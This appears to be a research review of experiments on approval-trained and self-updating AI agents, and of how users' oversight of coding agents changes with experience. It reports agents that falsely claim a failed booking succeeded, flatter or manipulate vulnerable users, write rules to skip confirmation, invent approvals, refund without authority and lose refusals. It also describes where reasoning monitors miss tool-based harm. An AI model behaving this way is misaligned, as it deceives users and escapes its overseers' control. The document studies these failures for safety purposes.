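In the therapy setting, a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages them. In the advice setting, a user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. Users who go ahead have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. In the political setting, users want the chatbot to agree with them. In the booking setting, an agent tries to book a flight, for example, but the tool returns an error that the user cannot see.

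The training loop imitates online learning from real users. In each round, the current model talks to simulated users, and the researchers update it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it needs only individual answers marked good or bad.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The booking agent got poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to avoid mentioning it by claiming that the booking had succeeded, discouraging the user from booking at all, or carrying on as if it had not yet tried, for instance by requesting more details. These requests delayed the bad news, much as Composer's questions put off risky edits.

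The false claim of success is deceptive inflation, since it leads the user to overestimate the work. In the ask-or-act model, d is zero while the conversation lasts, so the agent receives no penalty for a hidden failure. But lying about a failed booking isn't overreach, since the user asked for the booking. The experiment supports the second link by showing that approval can override earlier safety training, but it doesn't show that approval teaches an agent to exceed its scope.

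### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing "gameable" users, who could be led to approve of harmful answers, with users who rewarded good advice. The chatbot received a short background on each user that hinted at whether they were easily persuaded.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the two groups differed in ways other than a background describing the user as gullible.

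Averages hide this kind of behaviour. If an evaluator tests such a chatbot on 1,000 typical users, only about 20 will see it. Standard tests of flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. An agent might similarly learn to keep asking permission from users who complain about surprises and to stop asking those who never check its work, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

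### Remedies that partly backfired

The researchers first mixed general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

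In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming success. The agent instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often missed this behaviour, so training kept rewarding it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected harmful answers well, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline conversations that passed the filter.

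A developer who filters out obvious overreach could face the same problem. If the filter removes sessions in which an agent deleted files without asking, training can still reward the agent for moving files somewhere the user won't find them.

### What later work changed

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old and small. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released the following spring, gave these findings some support from a live product, but it was inconclusive.

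*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. The researchers scored how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others, then compared the scores with model size. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

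The reversal is surprising because the therapy and advice settings both involve someone considering harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Once they described the chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer more exploitative. When they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better both to explicit reasons for caution and to subtle signs that a user wants approval.

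Safety training also offered more protection than the earlier results suggested. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of that size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think the training method helps explain this. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful answer could be included if it earned a high rating. The later experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With five answers per prompt, a behaviour that the model hardly ever produces rarely appears in training.

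So training on approval can lead to manipulation but doesn't have to. The situation of a company with millions of conversations to choose from is closer to the first experiment than to the second, because even very rare behaviour will appear somewhere in its logs.

### Patient and impatient users

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details before generating an image. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each, and had a model write a short request from the rest. The assistant, based on the small open model Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but was supposed to answer only the question asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details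 that this description included.

The reward applied to the whole conversation, so the model was also rewarded for good questions that contributed to the final result. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't press thumbs-up on clarifying replies, so a model trained on thumbs-up for single messages would often get no reward for asking such questions.

One version of the assistant trained with a patient user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user who stopped answering after a number of questions chosen at random in advance. If the assistant could ask up to B questions, the probability that the impatient user would answer no more than b of them was (b/B)^1.5. With a limit of ten, for example, the probability of five or fewer answers was 35%.

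When the user was patient and the assistants could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details, the one trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, and the one trained with impatient users recovered 76.4%. All three recovered less than 20% when they could not ask questions, so training had mostly improved the assistants' questions rather than their guesses. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient.

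The researchers also let the assistants decide when to stop, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail. Both trained versions asked too few questions. With a patient user, the patient-trained assistant asked on average 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the impatient-trained one asked 4.8 fewer. Letting the assistants decide when to stop lowered the share of details recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points across the tests.

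This is weak evidence that training suppresses questions. The untrained assistant rarely asked anything when free to choose, and both trained versions asked more. Training also fixed the number of questions, so the assistants never learned from the reward when to stop asking. The assistant trained with impatient users may have stopped earlier because it had practised on shorter conversations, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

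The researchers then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and their results were closer to the target. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was longer. An agent can therefore need fewer answers because it asks better questions.

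### How a second question can disappear

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) compared training methods on a task where they knew exactly how many questions the agent needed. A shopper mentions an item, such as a jacket, and the agent must identify it from a list of candidates. The agent can ask up to three questions. It scores 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question.

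The untrained model asked questions in 51.9% of the cases where it didn't need to, and asked none in 73.9% of the cases where it did. The researchers first trained it to imitate an ideal questioner, then applied three kinds of reinforcement learning to that version. The table shows how often each agent asked the right number of questions and then chose the right item.

| Training | When it needed two questions | When it needed three or more |
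|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The researchers ran each reinforcement learning method five times with different random seeds. In one of the GRPO runs, the agent stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that required more. ArCHer, which trains a second component to estimate the value of each message, didn't stop asking further questions so abruptly, but it often answered one question too early.

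The reward did not favour this behaviour. If two items remain and both are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The training process probably caused the loss, because only about 9% of the training conversations required more than one question, and GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so it does not distinguish a useful second question from a wasted one.

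Average reward was a poor warning sign. It was 0.938 after imitation and still 0.881 in the run where the agent had stopped asking second questions. An agent's rarest check-ins are often its most important ones, and training could remove them in the same way even with a well-designed reward.

BACE avoided the problem by leaving the question-writing model unchanged and training only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. That component received a list of the items still possible, and in over 99% of decisions it asked whenever more than one remained. Real agents rarely have such a list. In Bao and colleagues' method, the agent writes down what it needs and what is missing, and training compares messages sent in similar situations. On one set of booking tasks with incomplete replies, a small model trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% with GRPO.

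### Rewarding useful questions

Other researchers reward good questions directly, which requires a way to calculate what a question is worth.

CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measures how much the user's reply helps. Suppose someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The agent asks which year they mean. A frozen copy of the model then estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the value of the question is

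log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the value is log 3, about 1.1. The method multiplies this value by 0.3 to get the reward. This reward applies only when the agent asks a question, so a separate reward covers whether it asks. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. The table shows the effect of each reward.

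| Rewards in addition to answer accuracy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Usefulness only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Training can clearly increase good questions, but it also increased unnecessary ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so even with both rewards, roughly three in five of the agent's questions would be about clear requests. When the model under training judged its own questions instead of a frozen copy doing so, it did much worse, asking about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

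In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded the agent for putting its reasoning and question in the right format, and had another model grade the question for qualities such as relevance and precision. They did not measure the effect of the reply. On booking tasks, success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training on pairs of successful and failed conversations worked almost as well, at 45.7%. SpeakRL's reward does not penalize needless questions, which the researchers acknowledge could encourage an agent to ask too many.

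Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied incomplete bug reports. They removed different kinds of information from 500 reports and measured which omissions were most strongly associated with a coding agent's failures. Error messages mattered most. Their model, CLARITI, earns a reward based on four equally weighted scores:

- whether the report already answers its questions
- whether the questions are specific to this report
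- whether the user could answer them
- how important the missing information is

If a set of questions fails an early test, it gets no reward for later tests, so the model can't earn reward by asking about things the user has already explained.

Without questions, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs. With CLARITI's questions it fixed 36.8%, close to the 41.6% it fixed when given complete reports. With GPT-5's questions the agent fixed 35.6%, three fewer bugs out of 250, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, compared with CLARITI's 3.0. When the researchers removed the score for whether users could answer a question, the agent fixed 24.4%, only two percentage points more than with no questions.

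Bao and colleagues found something similar when they simply told an agent that the user's replies might be incomplete. The agent asked questions five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate hardly changed. It could not tell which information it lacked, and marked as missing about half of the details it had already received.

### Training that produces too many questions

Simulated users can also teach an agent to ask too many questions, because training doesn't account for the time a real user would spend answering unless the researchers add a penalty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on tasks where simulated users withheld details at first. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Its developers reduced the problem by penalising needless follow-up questions and replies that asked for clarification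 instead of answering.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the reward depended on how much information the agent obtained. The agent learned to repeat vague questions, presumably because the simulated user volunteered useful details in reply. A real person might answer one vague question helpfully but probably wouldn't keep doing so. The researchers then trained the agent with a stricter simulated user.

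### How simulated users differ from real ones

The simulated impatient user in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues had a fixed limit, regardless of what the assistant asked. Real participants, however, answered fewer questions from the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough, so their patience depends on what they think another answer would achieve.

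None of these simulated users becomes less careful after months of good results. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopper, for example, answered the thousandth question as accurately as the first. This keeps q at 1 in the ask-or-act model, so the experiments can't test the third and fourth links, in which users review less and catch less overreach.

Simulated users can also miss the same errors as the models they interact with. In three of their four settings, Williams and colleagues used the same model as the agent they trained and as the source of the users' ratings. Acikgoz and colleagues used one Claude model to play the user and grade the questions. If that model treats an unhelpful question as reasonable, neither the user's reply nor the grade will reveal the problem. The choice of model can also change the result. In a preliminary test, Bao and colleagues trained agents with either a smaller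 or a larger simulated user. The agents at first did better with the user they had trained with, but the order reversed later in training.

Simulated users may even like questions more than real users do. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user a question raised simulated ratings in the therapy and advice settings. Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts from real users, asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts and simulated ratings measure different things, but the contrast means simulated ratings can't establish the first link, that real users approve more when an agent doesn't ask.

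The clarification experiments also detect mistakes more reliably than users do. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's agent lost reward for every wrong item, which corresponds to d = 1. If unnoticed mistakes count as successes, guessing between two remaining items earns 1 − d on average, while asking still earns 0.9, so guessing would earn more if users noticed fewer than one mistake in ten.

### Clarifying a request and asking permission

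Most of these experiments concern clarification, where the agent lacks a fact it needs to do the task, such as which folder the user means. A wrong guess usually makes the task fail, so a reward for completing the task encourages the agent to ask. That reward doesn't encourage the agent to ask permission before deleting a file such as .env.old, unless it also checks for unauthorised changes. The agent already knows how to delete the file, and the folder will look tidy whether or not it asks.

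An agent could therefore become better at clarifying requests while asking permission less often. Bao and colleagues came closest to observing this. Their reward measured whether the agent completed the task, but not whether the agent confirmed actions with the user first. They report that after training, agents acted without confirmation, and warn that this could harm real users.

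## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own memory and instructions

A self-updating agent learns by writing notes, instructions or tools for itself, which the software around it loads into later sessions. Researchers usually call these self-evolving agents, a broader term that also includes agents that retrain themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)* defines them as systems that repeatedly modify their own components, guided by a score, a written critique or some other signal of success. A self-updating agent needs no training run, so a complaint can change its behavior the same day.

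Experiments with agents that rewrite their own memory and instructions mainly concern the second link of the hypothesis, that updates act on differences in feedback. Nobody reviews the agents' work in these experiments, so they can't show whether users grow less careful.

### From a complaint to a standing rule

Das and colleagues divide an update into two steps. The agent first reflects, recording what it learned from a task and the feedback on it. It then promotes the lesson by copying it somewhere that will affect later tasks, such as an instruction file. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's next response as

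y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new request, M(x) is the set of stored notes the software retrieves for it, and θ is the model's weights. Learning changes M but not θ.

Suppose the cautious agent in the folder example can update itself. It asks whether to delete .env.old, and twenty minutes later the user replies, "No, keep that one. And please stop holding everything up with questions." The agent correctly concludes that the user lost time because of a confirmation request. It then adds a rule to its instruction file: "When the user is busy, do not wait for confirmation. Choose the most sensible option and report it afterwards."

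The next week the user, who is in meetings all day, asks the agent to look for a cheaper flight to a conference. The agent finds one, cancels the existing booking and buys the new, non-refundable ticket. The user had authorised only a search. The rule doesn't mention folders, although the complaint was about one. The file also doesn't record that the user answered no to the original question, so the agent has dropped a habit that had just saved a database key.

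### How SEABench works

SEABench, a benchmark built by Das and colleagues, tests whether useful updates like this one cause harm later. The agent is a personal assistant to a fictional woman called Alice and can access 89 files of her data, including emails, calendar entries, bank records and health data. The researchers separately tested three places where the agent can store updates: the instruction files it always reads, the procedures that govern its memory, and its reusable tools.

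The researchers use 48 sequences of tasks, one for each combination of the three places, four areas of activity and four kinds of harm. Each sequence starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent can update itself. The researchers then switch off updating and give the agent five safety tests, each of which it can complete without doing harm. A frozen copy of the agent, which receives no updates, takes the same tests.

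During the ordinary tasks, a language model judged whether the agent had completed the work, and the agent received this judgement as feedback from the user or the environment. It could try each task up to three times. A separate judge scored safety, but the agent never saw those scores. The feedback was therefore like that of a user who looks only at the finished result. Such a user can reward thoroughness but can't penalise a breach they don't see.

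Das and colleagues ran the sequences with three models, for a total of 720 safety tests. The updated agents failed 316 of them, or 43.9%, and the frozen agents failed none. Updating also raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. Failure rates ranged from 30.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Agents failed most often after updates to tools, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory.

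### Why 43.9% is not a natural rate

The researchers searched for these failures. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the frozen agent passed. A program then rewrote each task up to five times to find a version that the updated agent would fail and the frozen agent would pass. The frozen agents' perfect record is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the tests, and the 43.9% figure is weak evidence of how often self-updating agents fail in ordinary use. The experiment does establish that ordinary-looking tasks can lead an agent to write updates that later cause harm.

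A broader comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the frozen agents 833 times (24.3%), so the frozen agents were also far from safe. The updated agent alone failed in 514 cases, and the frozen agent alone in 242. The difference is about eight failures per hundred attempts, much smaller than in the headline result.

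The rate in ordinary use may be lower than even eight per hundred, since the program was rewriting tasks to catch out the updated agents. Many of the attempts were also variations on the same task, so the comparison contains less independent evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Still, the direction of the effect is clear, and a company running an agent for millions of people would care about a much smaller increase.

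### Permission to skip confirmation

Guardrail erosion is the closest of the four kinds of harm in SEABench to scope expansion. The updated agents failed 45.0% of the tests for it. Das and colleagues found that the failures occurred when updates allowed agents to skip confirmation for the sake of completeness, because a task was urgent, or because they were reusing an earlier procedure.

One agent running Kimi K2.5 wrote itself the instruction "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source". A user, Alice, later asked it to tell a colleague that a supplier's paperwork was still pending. The agent instead produced a document stating that Finance and Legal had cleared the supplier, and claimed authority for five-day extensions. The instruction let the agent assume it had approval in cases where needing approval had been a reason to stop.

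Agents skipped confirmation about as often as they failed in other ways. The failure rate was 45.0% for skipping confirmation, for inventing facts, and for carrying information or rules into the wrong context, and 40.6% for breaches of privacy. This suggests that skipping confirmation is one result of a general tendency to draw lessons that are too broad.

Some SEABench failures aren't overreach, because the user asked for the harmful action. In one published example, Alice tells the agent to send a friend her insurance numbers and bank details along with a message about dinner. The updated agent complies, and the benchmark counts this as a privacy failure. A good assistant would have questioned the request, but Alice did authorise it. Other tests refer to habits that only the updated agent has, as when Alice asks for "my usual complete coordination note". Part of the gap between the two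 agents may arise because the updated agent is better able to interpret such requests.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Kimi K2.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so Das and colleagues could check whether updates changed its reasoning too. They had another model read 480 pieces of reasoning, mark each risk, such as an unsupported claim or a plan to share private information, and note whether the agent later dealt with it. The frozen agents left 27.8% of these risks unresolved, and the updated agents left 46.6%. The share of reasoning in which the agent recognised a safety boundary and overrode it rose from 20.8% to 39.2%.

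The researchers used these patterns to build a monitor. A statistical classifier first looks for suspicious sequences, such as a risk that the agent notices, sets aside and then includes in its plan. A language model then reads the flagged reasoning and judges whether the risk is still present in the final plan. When tested on reasoning the researchers had not used to build it, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

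The false alarms would matter more in practice, because harmful outputs made up 41% of the test and would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. If ten outputs in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 96 others. If a user had to approve every flagged action, most of the requests would be for harmless ones.

The monitor was also weakest on changes to tools, the updates that did the most damage. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions and 88.9% of those caused by changed memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can be sensible even when the tool's code contains the mistake. In one case, an agent running GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a tool for coordinating hiking trips that hid booking references only if the agent switched that option on,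 which a plan to "use the trip coordinator" would not reveal.

The method also requires access to the full reasoning. The developer of Grok 4.3, the third model, encrypts the model's reasoning, and OpenAI provides only summaries for GPT 5.6 Luna. When the researchers analysed those summaries, the share of unresolved risks was slightly lower for the updated agents than for the frozen ones, so the warning sign that the monitor relies on was missing.

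### Copying whatever earned good ratings

The SEABench judge assessed whether the agent had finished the job. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, came closer to approval signals by storing users' ratings in the agent's memory. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm.

The researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that matched what had succeeded before but harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the history, none of the models chose such harmful actions.

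The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the result measures how readily a model copies a bad lesson, not how often it would learn one. A reminder to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In another experiment, the agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of customer service with simulated users. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

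This is the clearest example of approval teaching a self-updating agent to exceed its authority, although it comes from a single simulation with few test requests. It differs from the ask-or-act model, in which approval rewards overreach only when the user fails to notice it. Here the customer notices the refund and is delighted, while the shop loses the money and gives no rating. An agent that serves one party with another party's money, data or time can therefore learn to overreach even when the person rating it watches closely.

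### Learning only from finished tasks

Agents can also become less cautious even when their memory contains no ratings or bad advice. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. Before it had any strategies to consult, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. Afterwards it refused 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

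To find out why this happens, Zhao and colleagues studied agents that stored lessons only from harmless web and household tasks. All seven models they tested still became more likely to carry out harmful instructions. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the lessons, rather than the longer prompt, caused nearly all of the increase.

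They also read the cases where a stored lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons described how to do something. Some were generic procedures, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and others were steps that are harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame.

Obeying a harmful instruction differs from overreach because the person giving the instruction wants the result, but the same explanation probably applies to both. A memory of finished tasks contains many examples of acting and few of holding back. If an agent asks about a deletion and the user says no, the agent may have no success to record, even though asking prevented a deletion the user didn't want.

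Memory can also make an agent too cautious. Zhao and colleagues added the agent's refusals of harmful tasks to its stored experience, which largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun refusing those too. An agent that recorded every justified question in its notes might similarly start asking about everything.

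### The alignment tipping process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that were trained to favour one behaviour but later rewarded for another. The title refers to the point at which this later experience influences the agents' behaviour more than their training does. The agents' weights stay fixed, and each new prompt includes a record of their past choices and rewards.

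In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra 0.5-point deduction was worthwhile if the tool raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. Using the tool therefore resembles a check-in, which is a small burden that is worthwhile when a lot is at stake.

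The researchers gave the agents rounds of easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. They tested an untrained version of the small model Qwen3-4B and two versions trained to use the tool, one with GRPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
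|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The agents reasonably learned to skip the tool on easy problems, but they then skipped it on hard ones too. An agent might similarly apply a habit learned on temporary files to credentials. The two versions trained to use the tool lost the most accuracy and finished below the untrained one. However, accuracy fluctuated a lot between rounds, and the untrained model lost only 4.5 points while using the tool about half as often, so taking fewer precautions did not always make results much worse.

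The second experiment was a game for eight agents, with versions trained not to collude. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude and then saw what the others had done. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. When collusion needed only two or four agents, it succeeded early and spread. When it needed six or eight, the first attempts failed, and collusion often fell to almost nothing by the last round.

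So the same learning process can weaken a rule or reinforce it, depending on whether the agent benefits from breaking it. For an agent that learns from its users, that depends largely on how often users catch violations.

Trained agents also kept to their roles better in a third experiment, in which groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. An agent broke its role if it failed to push in its assigned direction. Violations increased over six rounds among untrained agents but stayed low among those trained with DPO.

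### Approval, task success and payoffs

Only one group of these experiments used ratings of how satisfied someone was.

| Experiment | What the agent learned from | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEABench | A model's judgement of whether the task was complete | Skipped authorisation, privacy breaches, invented facts and misapplied rules |
| Customer service, sales, medicine and finance | User feedback, either written by hand or simulated | Choices that harmed the user or the business |
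| Coding agent | Strategies from ordinary software problems | Refusal of requests for malicious code |
| Web and household agents | Experience of harmless tasks | Compliance with harmful instructions |
| Mathematics with a tool | Points for correct answers, minus costs | Use of the tool and accuracy |
| Collusion and bargaining games | Payoffs and other agents' behaviour | Collusion and departures from an assigned role |

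None of the feedback came from real users. The experiments give fairly strong evidence that success makes self-updating agents more willing to act, and much weaker evidence that users' approval does the same. Success and approval may be hard to separate in practice, because people usually approve when an agent finishes the job.

### Harmless updates that add up

A developer who reads the rule about busy users might spot the danger. It's harder to spot when no single rule is at fault. Suppose an agent writes three rules over a month:

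- Delete temporary files without asking.
- Treat files ending in .old as temporary.
- Tidy the project folder at the end of each task.

Each rule is reasonable, and the user might approve all of them. Together they allow the agent to delete .env.old at the end of a task unrelated to tidying. This is selection-induced boundary drift, in which an agent keeps a series of updates that are each acceptable alone but together widen its authority.

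*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of 683 papers, explains how selection could cause such drift. After a task, an agent may choose among several possible updates, and it tends to keep those that seem most useful. But a rule's success in one task doesn't give the agent permission to apply it more widely. If the agent also discards records of its refusals, corrections and near misses, it has little evidence to weigh against a rule that saves time.

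There is little evidence for this. The survey cites systems that turn successful episodes into reusable skills, an attack in which lessons that were correct in one setting did harm in another, and a system whose scoring rule changed along with the agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of this work shows how common drift is when nobody is attacking the agent. They treat such drift as a possibility to test with ordinary tasks and a fixed set of safety questions.

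Perhaps the closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who varied how many stored lessons a GPT-4o agent retrieved at once. Each lesson was harmless on its own, but the agent behaved unsafely more often when it retrieved more of them. The tests did not measure whether the agent was claiming wider authority. SEABench compares an agent that has all its updates with one that has none, so it can't distinguish one bad rule from several that are bad only in combination.

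If drift of this kind is common, approving updates one at a time will not prevent it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized? (2026)* argues that an agent should not automatically keep its old permissions after it changes, and that a fixed ceiling should limit any authority it gains.

### Written rules compared with weight training

People can read a written rule and delete it. The user who lost money on the flight could open the instruction file and remove the sentence about busy users. Nobody can do that with a learned behavior spread across billions of weights. A bad written rule also usually affects only one person's agent.

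Reading the rules only helps if someone recognises that one is dangerous, and few users would have spotted the optional redaction in the hiking tool. A lesson may also survive elsewhere after the user deletes the original. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which agents turned poisoned records into reusable skills, and 80.0% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded after the source records were gone.

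Written rules can also change behaviour much faster than training can. In the ask-or-act model, forty updates raised the share of actions taken without asking from 20% to 83%. One sentence in an instruction file could do the same at once, and no equivalent of the KL penalty limits how much that sentence can change the agent's behaviour.

Shao and colleagues observed a similar contrast. The safety of two small models, measured every ten steps, declined gradually over 200 steps of training on problems the models had set themselves, whereas the customer-service agent's safety collapsed within ten rounds. The models and tests differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that occasional checks are more likely to catch a decline caused by weight training than one caused by a new memory.

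Training a model's weights can also change how it responds to its memory. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models resisted misleading lessons in their memory before and after self-play, in which a model trains its weights on tasks it generates itself. Resistance fell from 61.0% to 34.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 56.1% to 36.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although it rose slightly for a smaller coding model. Over the same training, the average success rate of attacks that tried to make Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests fell from 19.2% to 12.8%. A developer who ran only the standard safety tests would have seen this improvement but not the model's reduced resistance to misleading memories.

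## How users' review of agents changes with experience

The third link in the hypothesis is that people review an agent's work less as the agent begins to seem reliable. Experiments with simulated users can't test this, so the evidence comes from usage records, surveys and experiments with real people, most of it published in 2026.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that developers can review both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. They can do this before an action by answering a permission prompt, during the work by watching and interrupting, or afterwards by inspecting the result. Review can decline at one of these points while it increases at another.

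### More automatic approval and more interruptions

When Anthropic collected the data for its usage study, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it.

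Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but with a different strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures could also mean something less reassuring, that experienced users object less often overall. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone using automatic approval can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if total objections fell. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with overreach. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

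The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also says that software is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields may supervise agents differently.

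Sometimes people intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Neither figure measures how often people would have caught a harmful action.

### Approval of finished code

*Habituation at the Gate* offers better evidence that scrutiny declines. It found that as reviewers gained experience, they approved more of agents' code and left 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. They had not become more lenient in general, because approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

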